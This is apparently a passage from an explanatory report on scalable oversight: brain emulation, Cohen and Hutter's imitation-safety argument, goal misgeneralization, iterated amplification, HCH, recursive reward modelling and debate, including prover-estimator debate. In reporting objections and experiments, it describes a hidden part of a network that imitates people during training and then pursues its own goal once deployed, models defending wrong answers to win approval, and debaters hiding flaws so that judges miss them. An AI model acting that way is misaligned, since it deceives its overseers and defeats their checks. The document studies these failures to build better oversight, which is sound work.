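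Brain mapping has improved fastest. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and of two adult fruit flies, which have roughly a thousand times as many. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by one of the report's authors, argues that new methods could map a mouse brain of 70 million neurons in about five years for $100 million. Mapping a human brain at the same price per neuron would still cost over $120 billion.

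Recording neural activity is further behind, as no experiment has yet captured nearly all of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire. The wiring diagrams also lack information about key proteins, and most models leave out the hormones and other chemicals that change how neurons respond. Nobody knows which of these details a faithful copy needs.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. A German team has shown that a simulated network the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, can run on the JUPITER supercomputer. But a network's size is little evidence that it has the right contents. The mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny said that "we can't make simulations of the brain", only simulations as big as one (Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*).

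Copying a particular living person is harder still, because the electron microscopy used to see individual connections generally needs preserved tissue. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review predicting that future copies will combine detailed maps of small samples with ordinary brain scans of the person. In November 2026, Stanford announced a plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data its scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Asimov Press and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both estimate that a human emulation will take a few decades. For now, anyone building on copied human thought has to work with outputs and text.

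### Would a copy of a human seize control?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue that even a very advanced imitator would very probably not wipe out humanity. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had, so an AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so the better the training works, the less likely this outcome becomes.

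Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. One, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might adopt the first, and the best possible way to achieve almost anything might start with taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that no person has ever acted optimally in this sense, so the whole training record contradicts the simpler idea. An AI clever enough to take over the world could surely tell human plans from optimal ones. I think their reply is right, at least for situations that resemble the training record.

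Yudkowsky objects that an AI has to be able to plan to predict people who plan, and that the part of it that plans may discover that controlling people is useful. The reply is that an AI can make a plan without acting on it. A planning procedure needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. If the AI is imitating someone who is trying to buy computers, it gives the procedure that person's goal and options, and uses the resulting plan to predict the person's next email. This answers the claim that the ability to plan is dangerous in itself, but it doesn't rule out that part of the network has a goal of its own.

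The strongest objection, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, rests on that possibility. If such a part forms and works out that it is in training, it could imitate people perfectly so that training does not change it, then pursue its own goal once people start using the system.

Cohen and Hutter give two replies. The first is that such a part would have no reason to model the world beyond the current prediction, because nothing it did in training ever had a visible effect there. This seems weak for language models, whose training text includes many descriptions of how companies train and release them. The second, better reply is that during training the hidden part does nothing useful except approve the output of the part that imitates people. A constant "yes" would do as well, so training should gradually turn the hidden part into something more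 useful, whatever its goals. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument depends on the design of the network and isn't conclusive. Without experiments, the disagreement is unresolved, though the objection also gives no reason to think the hidden part is likely to form.

Human records may also contain little evidence of what people would do with a chance to take control, because hardly anyone has had one. Someone running as a million fast copies would have far more power than any dictator. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that even a faithful emulation, which it calls aligned "in a sense", would be in a unique and extreme position, very powerful and cut off from humanity. These problems weaken the claim that a copy wouldn't seize power, but do little to weaken the claim that few people would accept extinction. Neither claim covers fraud, blackmail and other harms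 that are well within human ability and appear often in human records.

### Same behaviour, different aims

A copy can match the original throughout training and still have learned a different aim. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. The researchers gave a language model ten worked examples of sums such as *j* + *o* − 6, in which the computer asks for the value of each letter and then answers. Every example had two unknown letters. The model also did well on sums with one or three, but when asked for 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?"

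The examples fitted two rules, "ask for what you need to know" and "ask at least one question before answering". The prompt also said to give the answer once all the values were known, but the model behaved as if it had learned the second rule.

In another experiment, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a guide that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the guide, although it could observe the penalties it received for doing so. An agent that broke down or moved at random would have scored better.

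The same ambiguity arises when an AI imitates a good human assistant. In nearly all the recorded cases, doing what is good for the client also pleases the client, so the records can't show which the assistant was aiming for. More varied examples help. In a third experiment, an agent trained only on short games kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, and training it on longer games fixed this. To train the imitator, the developer would similarly need records of the rare occasions when a good assistant told a client something unwelcome.

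Later RL can also make a good copy of people less like them by making rare actions common, as it did with the invented memory in the condolence letters. Suppose people would take some ruthless action one time in a million, and the reward model scores it 5 points above everything else. By the same formula, its probability rises to 2.2% when the penalty on drift is 0.5, and to 99.8% when it is 0.25. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on the ruthless action being rare among humans, and enough RL removes that protection. They say the argument doesn't extend to RL agents that plan for the long term, which they consider a real extinction risk. The leading language models of 2026 are trained by both imitation and RL, so the argument only partly covers them.

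### Speed and numbers

A perfect copy of a competent analyst would at first be no wiser than the analyst, but it could work faster, go without sleep and run as many instances at once. As *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* points out, an imitator can also make decisions when the human is unavailable. If a company ran 500 copies, each working 20 times as fast as the analyst, they would do 10,000 years of the analyst's work in one year.

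On some tasks this amounts to greater ability. If the analyst has a 1% chance of finding a proof in a week, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can identify a valid one. Speed alone can matter too. The AI that out-persuaded champion debaters lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its responses to roughly human length and speed.

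It is different when nobody can check the answer. If the analyst tends to overrate companies with charming founders, all 500 copies will too, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. Extra time helps an analyst who was in a hurry, but may not help one who is missing an idea. Some evidence also takes time to arrive, however fast the copies think. A thousand fast copies of a physicist from 1870 would still have had to wait for someone to build the apparatus that could test the theory of the luminiferous aether.

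## How could copied reasoning be extended past human level?

Five hundred copies of an analyst would repeat the analyst's mistakes if they all answered the same question, but if each took a different part of it, together they might reach an answer the analyst could not have reached alone. **Iterated amplification**, Paul Christiano's proposal, turns this division of labour into a training method.

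### How the method works

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
model = a network trained to imitate the person
repeat:
    team  = the person + many copies of the model
    model = a new network trained to reproduce the team's answers
```

Forming the team is called **amplification**, and training the new model is called **distillation**. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version of the method, the developer repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

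Suppose Helen is an excellent personal assistant, and a developer has trained a model, A₀, that imitates her almost perfectly. A client asks whether to sell the family business. Helen has one afternoon, which isn't enough to look into it properly, so she splits the question into ten parts and gives each to a copy of A₀. One copy reads the accounts, another looks up sales of similar firms, and a third works out which relatives would lose their jobs. Each copy does what Helen would do if she had the whole afternoon for that part, but much faster. Helen reads the ten answers, decides how much the jobs should count against the price, and writes her advice. The developer then trains a new model, A₁, to answer questions like the client's directly with advice like Helen's.

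In the second round, Helen works with ten copies of A₁. When she asks one of them what the business is worth, the answer is about as good as what Helen and ten helpers would produce together. She combines ten answers of that quality, and A₂ learns to reproduce the result.

If nothing is lost in any round, A₁ does the work of 11 Helens and A₂ does the work of 1 + 10 × 11 = 111. After four rounds, the number is 11,111. The developer never has to run that many copies at once, because each round adds only one layer, and the final model answers on its own.

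In practice, distillation loses some of the team's ability. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a summary that includes Christiano's comments, describes each round as taking a system from ability *X* to *X* + *a* − *d*, where *a* is the gain from amplification and *d* the loss from distillation. The method works only while *a* is greater than *d*. Suppose the team is always 10% better than the model, and the new model loses 4% of the team's ability. Each round then multiplies ability by 1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056, which doubles it in about 13 rounds. If the new model loses 10% instead, ability falls by 1% each round.

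### A person who can consult copies of themselves

Christiano also describes the limit of this process, in which a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this **HCH**, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offered it as his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

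HCH resembles his other idea of asking what someone would conclude after long deliberation, but it divides the thinking among many copies who each work briefly. If every copy works for an hour and asks ten questions, a tree with six levels below the first contains 1,111,111 hours of work, or about 127 years of uninterrupted thought.

A reader called cousin_it pointed out in a comment on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) that, because the definition refers to itself, many different sets of answers could satisfy it, some of them strange. For example, if Hugh always repeats his machine's answer, "yes" at every level fits the definition as well as "no" at every level. Training in separate rounds avoids this, because the first model answers without help and every later answer is based on someone's own work.

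### What replaces winning

AlphaGo Zero also improved by learning to imitate a slower and better version of itself.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the better answer | A search that uses the network 1,600 times | A person who consults many copies of the model |
| What the next model learns | To propose the search's moves directly | To give the team's answers directly |
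| What defines "better" | The result of the game | The person's choices about how to split questions and combine answers |

The last row shows the main difference. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Dario Amodei explain that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces a training signal that already exists, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. Nobody has to write down how much a cousin's job is worth, because Helen makes that judgement when she combines the answers. The model learns it along with everything else.

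The drawback is that no final score corrects Helen's mistakes. If AlphaGo Zero's network had overrated some pattern of stones, it would have lost games and learned to rate the pattern lower. If Helen overrates companies with charming founders, that bias will affect which questions she asks and how she weighs the answers, and every later model will learn it from her.

People can still bring in facts when they answer the smallest questions, at the bottom of the tree. OpenAI gives the example of defending a computer network. A person splits this into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact, and keeps splitting until someone only has to say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. People have a chance of finding mistakes when the smallest questions are about things they can check, but if those questions are matters of opinion, the tree is only a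 way of arranging opinions.

### Three conditions

For the final model to be both very capable and safe, at least three things have to be true.

**Distillation has to give the new model the same aims as the team.** In his comments on the 2020 summary, Christiano says he has in mind an AI that tries to do what people want and never deliberately does something catastrophic. It may still make honest mistakes. In the summary's example, an AI painting a wall should aim to use the colour the user wants, even if it guesses the colour wrong.

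A copy can behave well throughout training and still have learned a different aim. Repeating the process makes this worse, because a faulty model helps teach the next one. One proposed safeguard is for the team, Amp(M), to examine M whenever there is a change in the behaviour M is learning to imitate. Many copies of M then help the person look for flaws, although the copies may have the same flaws.

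**Amplification has to preserve aims.** A team of decent helpers can do something that none would do alone. One copy might find out which official has to approve the sale of the business, another might look into his debts, and a third might draft a friendly letter offering a loan. Each task could be ordinary office work, and they become a bribe only when someone combines them. Helen would notice the bribe if that happened at the top of the tree, but most of the combining happens further down.

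**People have to be able to break up any problem, given enough help.** The idea is that a person above some level of general ability could eventually solve anything that any intelligence could, given unlimited time, unlimited memory and equally able assistants. At least some people would have to be above that level.

The tree could satisfy this condition trivially if each person acted as a single transistor, so that together they formed a computer that could run any program. But the people's decency would then have no influence on what the program does. For the tree to be useful for safety, the people have to solve the problem while still understanding what they are doing. So the second and third conditions are in tension. A Helen who refuses every request whose purpose she can't see is safer, but her tree will solve fewer problems.

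### Errors in a large tree

Even a well-meaning tree makes mistakes. Suppose each question leads to ten sub-questions, with four levels below the first. The number of steps is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111

If each copy makes a mistake in its step 1% of the time, about 111 of the 11,111 steps will be wrong. The chance of no errors is 0.99¹¹¹¹¹, which is practically zero.

Voting helps a great deal if the errors are independent. Let three copies do every step, and keep the majority's answer. The wrong answer wins only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of

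3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

even if copies that go wrong always choose the same wrong answer. The expected number of errors falls to 3.3. With five voters it falls to 0.1, and the whole tree has about a 90% chance of being free of errors.

Now suppose one step in a thousand is a question Helen herself would get wrong, so every copy gives the same wrong answer. The average error rate is still 1%, but voting helps much less.

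| Votes per step | Expected errors if all errors are independent | Expected errors if every copy fails on one step in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 11.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 11.1 |

The remaining 11 errors are also the hardest to notice, because the vote on each is unanimous. Mixing different models would help only partly, because they often share mistakes too.

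A wrong step doesn't always make the final answer wrong, because Helen may notice that a valuation is absurd or ask for the same figure in two different ways. But an error near the top can make thousands of correct steps below it useless.

### When the steps are known

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The leading reasoning models of mid-2025 usually failed beyond about six disks when they had to produce the whole solution themselves.

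Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The model sees the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

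(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

With *p* at 99.9% and a million steps, this probability is practically zero for *k* = 1, about 35% for *k* = 2, and 99.9% for *k* = 3. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Voting this way also takes little compute, because most steps end as soon as the first *k* votes agree. In the 11,111-step tree, a lead of three would reduce the expected number of independent errors to about 0.01, using just over three votes per step.

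With *k* = 3, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because Meyerson and colleagues had found that such answers often came from confused reasoning.

The errors were not fully independent, but an earlier, smaller test had not revealed this. In that test, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the full run. The actual number was much higher when the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers removed some of the shared errors, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

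MAKER shows that unreliable calls can reliably carry out a very long plan. It doesn't show that they can make the plan, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. The researchers separate "execution" from "insight" and leave insight mostly to future work, though they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the models also choose how to split the problem. A tree of Helens could perfectly carry out a bad plan for the client, a failure that couldn't occur in this experiment.

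Splitting a task into pieces also isn't the only way to do long tasks, since single models can now complete much longer software tasks than they could in early 2025. When a program can check every piece, errors don't build up even without voting. For example, Lean checks every step of a proof, so a false intermediate result can't support a later one.

MAKER also leaves out distillation, since no new model learns from the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the full loop on five small computational tasks. In one, the model sees how a shuffle rearranges 64 items and has to say where a given item will be after up to 63 such shuffles. The answer for 40 shuffles follows from where the item is after 20 and where an item starting there goes in another 20. Repeating this split reduces the problem from 40 shuffles to 20,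 10, 5, 2 and finally 1, and anyone can look up the result of a single shuffle.

The model began by answering at random. It first learned the cases that need no help, then used those answers to learn slightly harder cases. It learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions and combine the answers, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. Each question took about twice as much computation as in ordinary training.

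Distillation lost some accuracy, so the model was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was also slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on the easier ones the team relied on it to answer. On these tasks, the losses were small enough for the process to keep working.

But the "person" in these experiments was a short program that always split the questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems this way.

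### Film reviews, relays and novels

Ought (2020), a non-profit, tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations to rebut them. Other participants judged single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The method accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

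Ought analysed 49 such arguments, of which 24 supported true claims. The method was right 69% of the time on arguments with two levels, whereas rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. It accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but missed the other 14 true ones.

Those figures come from settings that Ought chose after seeing the results. With other ways of combining the judgements, accuracy fell to 59% or 55%. The participants disagreed widely about the same steps, so the assumption of a 1% error rate looks far too optimistic for people doing this kind of work. If each judge were wrong one time in five, a majority vote of five judges on each step would still leave about 640 errors in a tree of 11,111 steps.

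Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but no short quotation made that clear. In other cases, the judges failed to notice that evidence was missing, which is hard to see from a single step. The second expert could only reply with quotations, not explain what was wrong.

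In another experiment, groups worked on math problems in relay, with each person getting about ten minutes. The groups struggled, and according to *solving math problems by relay*, it was unclear whether this was because of the problems, the teams or the software. One participant recalled spending his full ten minutes reading what others had tried. He made the most progress when there was a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The experiment is weak evidence about what people could do with an hour or a day each.

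The largest of these early experiments is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), in which OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The people who marked the summaries for training compared each one only with the text it was based on, so they didn't need to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that having them read whole books would have made each example more than 50 times as expensive.

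The models summarized 40 popular books from 2020 that they had not seen before. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level, as one would expect if errors accumulate. More training didn't solve this, and a model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every level. The experiment supports the claim that splitting a task makes it much easier to supervise, but not that repeated rounds keep improving the result. Wu and colleagues also never trained a model to go directly from a book to its summary, which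 would have been the distillation step for the whole task.

### What gets lost in the pieces

In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for her hand at a ball. A model that saw only that passage wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage", although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance. Giving the model more of the surrounding text could correct this mistake. A resentment that builds up through dozens of small remarks is harder to handle, because none of them is important enough to appear in a chapter summary.

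The GPT-3 models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, but current models can summarise a whole novel without splitting it up. Larger texts, such as twenty years of a company's correspondence, still have to be split. Reliability is also a reason to keep the pieces very small. If each MAKER call made *m* moves and the votes had to match exactly, the cost would rise by a factor of about 1/*p*^(*m* − 1). At 99% accuracy per move (*p* = 0.99), the cost would be 2.7 times as high for pieces of 100 moves and about 23,000 times as high for pieces of 1,000.

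Christiano and colleagues have a partial answer. In their experiments, the splitter saw only small parts of the material, but the model they were training read all of it. The model could also learn to solve the whole problem without following the steps that produced its training data. This would let it notice connections that no single helper had seen, but only if the team's answers already reflected some of them.

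Some skills are also hard to put into steps. An experienced doctor may see that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why. If the doctor is the person being copied, each copy can look at the patient and use the same skill. The difficulty comes when a task needs a skill that takes years to acquire and that nobody in the tree has. A hundred thousand people with an hour each can't become fluent in Japanese, and the notes they pass on contain only what they can put into words.

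AlphaGo Zero suggests how distillation might help. Its search examined moves one by one, and the network trained on the results learned to recognise good moves without searching. A model trained on a team's laborious answers could similarly learn to give such answers quickly. This only works if the team's answers are better than the model's own quick ones. In Go, the final score helped ensure that the search improved on the network's choices.

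Christiano and colleagues cite human organisations as evidence that teams can far outperform individuals. They add that copies of a model have advantages over employees. The copies don't compete for promotion, they can work one after another if the task is hard to divide, and they can be used inefficiently. Even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from the improvement.

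Critics reply that selfishness isn't the main reason large organisations struggle. Even colleagues who trust each other have trouble explaining a problem or working out whose contribution was wrong. Helen may receive ten confident answers about tax law and have no way to tell which one to doubt. Markets and production lines show that a lot of work divides well, but a general method has to divide every part of every problem, and one part that can't be divided could block the rest. This is a good argument against relying on amplification for everything, but amplification could still be used on the many tasks that do divide.

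It is uncertain how much computing and human work this method would need. Once trained, the final model needn't use more computing power than any other network of its size. Training it requires a person to show how to split questions. Christiano and colleagues reduced this work by training a second network to imitate that person, but they expect realistic tasks to need far more examples. Christiano thinks a safe method has to be about as good and efficient as the unsafe alternatives, because otherwise competition will push developers towards the unsafe ones.

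### Imitating the team or pleasing it

So far, each new model has learned by imitating the team. The developer could instead have the team score the model's answers and train the model by RL to get high scores. In his comments on the 2020 summary, Christiano says he prefers this for distillation.

Learning from comparisons has practical advantages over imitation alone. Wu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of single passages. A model that learned from 10,000 human-written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one that imitated 20,000 human-written summaries. Comparisons were also three times as quick to collect. With half as much data, the two methods did about equally well, so comparisons only became the better choice once the model had learned the basics from human-written summaries.

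Training for approval changes the argument for safety, though. Imitation training gives a model no incentive to do anything the team wouldn't do. Approval training rewards whatever the team scores highly, including answers the team wouldn't have thought of and wouldn't want if it understood them, such as the condolence letter with an invented memory. Someone who trusts iterated amplification because imitation seems safe therefore needs a different reason to trust the version with scores.

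Christiano replies that the judge is a person working with many copies of the previous model. This team should be more capable than the model it is training, whereas an unaided person couldn't understand what that model was doing at all. The model can also propose plans whose merits aren't obvious, because the team can examine a plan's long-term consequences before scoring it. This defence works only if the team can find the flaw in a bad answer, even when the model that wrote it is almost as capable as the team.

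## Can people judge work better than their own?

Human approval is a poor training signal for work that people can't judge well, such as a long report on selling a family business. It might become useful if other AI systems helped people judge the work, by checking parts of the report or arguing against it.

### Helpers that people can judge

Leike and colleagues proposed **recursive reward modelling** in 2018. People first use a reward model to train a system on tasks they can judge alone. That system then helps them judge a second system's work on harder tasks, the second helps them judge a third, and so on. The method is a form of iterated amplification that trains systems on scores instead of by imitation.

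For example, scoring a model that is learning to write fantasy novels means reading entire novels, which is slow and expensive. Helpers could summarise the plot, follow how each character develops, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can tell whether a helper does them well.

The checks have to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the ending makes sense, the writer can sacrifice the ending to improve what the helpers do check, just as the company in the budget example gave up privacy for speed. Leike and colleagues suggest having another AI search for aspects the checks miss.

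Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes build up from one level to the next. Suppose each level adds 1 percentage point of new errors and inherits half of the previous level's errors. The error rate then never exceeds 2%. If each level instead inherits 1.5 times the previous level's errors, the rate reaches 49% by the eighth level. The researchers hope to keep errors down by using several helpers at once, or by training helpers to find and correct mistakes.

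An AI helper trained on people's approval may learn to write reassuring summaries, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to defend wrong answers. One remedy is to reward an AI for finding faults in another AI's work.

### Debate

An AI critic rewarded for every fault people accept has an incentive to invent faults. Somebody has to answer its criticisms, and the critic may have a reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this exchange into a game. Two models, usually copies of the same network, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most useful true information. RL trains both models to win this zero-sum game.

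The rules allow both models to give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The debates are needed only for training. Afterwards, the developer can ask the model for its answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, suggests Alaska. The other, Bob, suggests Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the client's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, she loses, and the judge has had to settle only one fact about passports.

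A full comparison would also cover beaches, prices and weather, and every possible reply to every point, but the debate follows only one line of argument. That line is informative only if both models debate well, because then Alice's failure to raise a better objection to Bali is evidence that there isn't one. She also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, since abandoning her answer counts as losing.

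Debate relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Unlike ordinary RLHF, it rewards a second model for exposing a persuasive falsehood.

### How a long dispute becomes short

Debate works especially well for counting. There are 25 prime numbers up to 100. If Alice claims there are 26, she has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half she counted wrong, and Alice has to split it again.

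| Range in dispute | Primes in it | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 |
| 95–100 | 1 | 2 |
| 98–100 | 0 | 1 |
| 98–99 | 0 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 |

The judge now only has to check whether 99 is prime, and it isn't, because 9 × 11 = 99. The judge never had to count the primes. For a range of a trillion numbers, about 40 splits would be enough.

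Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to describe how far this can go. They model the person as a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. In the table, *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Who takes part | When the answer is yes | Problems the judge can settle |
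|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | *H*(*q*) | P |
| One model, which offers *x* | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| A second model, which replies with *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| Two models, for polynomially many rounds | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE |

In the third row, Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". **PSPACE** contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. Perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of turns is an example. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfectly played debate gives the right answer.

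The judge may not need to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge can decide essentially the same class of problems by consulting the transcript a number of times proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the size of the question.

The theorem assumes that both models have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always judges the final point correctly. Bob could beat Alice only because he knew the true count for every range. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also don't prove that training will find perfect play. Both models might become honest, stop encountering lies, forget how to expose them, and then lose to a dishonest opponent.

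*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* relaxes the assumption about computing power. Its rules require the honest side to simulate only polynomially many steps, whereas the original rules could require exponentially many. However, the models must write out the complete argument in a form people could check, so they can no longer go straight to the disputed point.

### Arguments with a fault nobody can find

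If Bob has only as much computing power as Alice, he may know that she is wrong without being able to show where. This is the **obfuscated arguments problem**, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments with debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers again. Let *N* be the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that *N* isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty. Alice claims that *N* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *N* into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring *N*. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked into ten smaller ones. With five rounds of splitting, Bob's guesses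 will lead to a given factor about once in 100,000 debates.

Alice wins almost every time, even though both models can detect that she is wrong. A mistake in a long financial model of the family business could go unnoticed in the same way, among hundreds of plausible assumptions.

**Prover-estimator debate** changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one, and only says how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses which of the smaller claims to pursue, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, a person judges the claim they have reached, and Alice's reward is

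*a* × (*verdict* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability, the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false, and *a* is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she accepted the estimate. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.

Suppose Alice makes five claims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each an 80% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 80% is too low. Four times out of five, the claim is true and she gains 0.2. Otherwise she loses 0.8, so on average she gains nothing. If all five claims were true and she could tell, she would gain 0.2 every time. So, on average, Bob loses from vague doubt when Alice has good evidence, but not when she is bluffing.

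In earlier rounds, Alice can also earn rewards by catching Bob in an inconsistency, such as calling a claim unlikely and then saying that all the evidence for it is probably true. The possible reward grows each round, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late makes up for her earlier losses.

### When the new protocol works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob doesn't need much more computing power than a dishonest Alice to compete successfully with her on average, even if the flaw in her argument is hidden. The bound on the size of Bob's program grows with the number of claims Alice makes at a time. It contains the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob by adjusting his probabilities until Alice can't tell them from the truth. Nobody could follow this procedure in practice, because it requires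 knowing the truth. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but he would still have to be found through training.

To be sure of winning, an honest Alice must know the answer to every smaller claim that might come up, and her argument must be **stable**, meaning that small doubts about its parts produce only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

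Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To reverse the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. This holds even if the studies tend to be wrong together. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the proof is certain to contain a mistake, so ρ is 100.

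If Alice's only good argument is unstable, she loses even though she is right. The method gives up some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove mathematical claims in Lean, where unstable arguments are harmless, and use prover-estimator debate for evidence from experiments.

The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main proof. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and fixed it, and the revision appeared in July 2026. The guarantee applies to average rewards rather than to the verdict of any particular debate. It also assumes that the people who judge the last step are right, so although Alice no longer gains by hiding the fault, she can still gain if a judge shares her mistake.

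### Experiments with weaker judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns choosing a pixel to reveal, and they couldn't lie about it.

| Pixels the judge saw | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate | Win rate if the liar could change its story |
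|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
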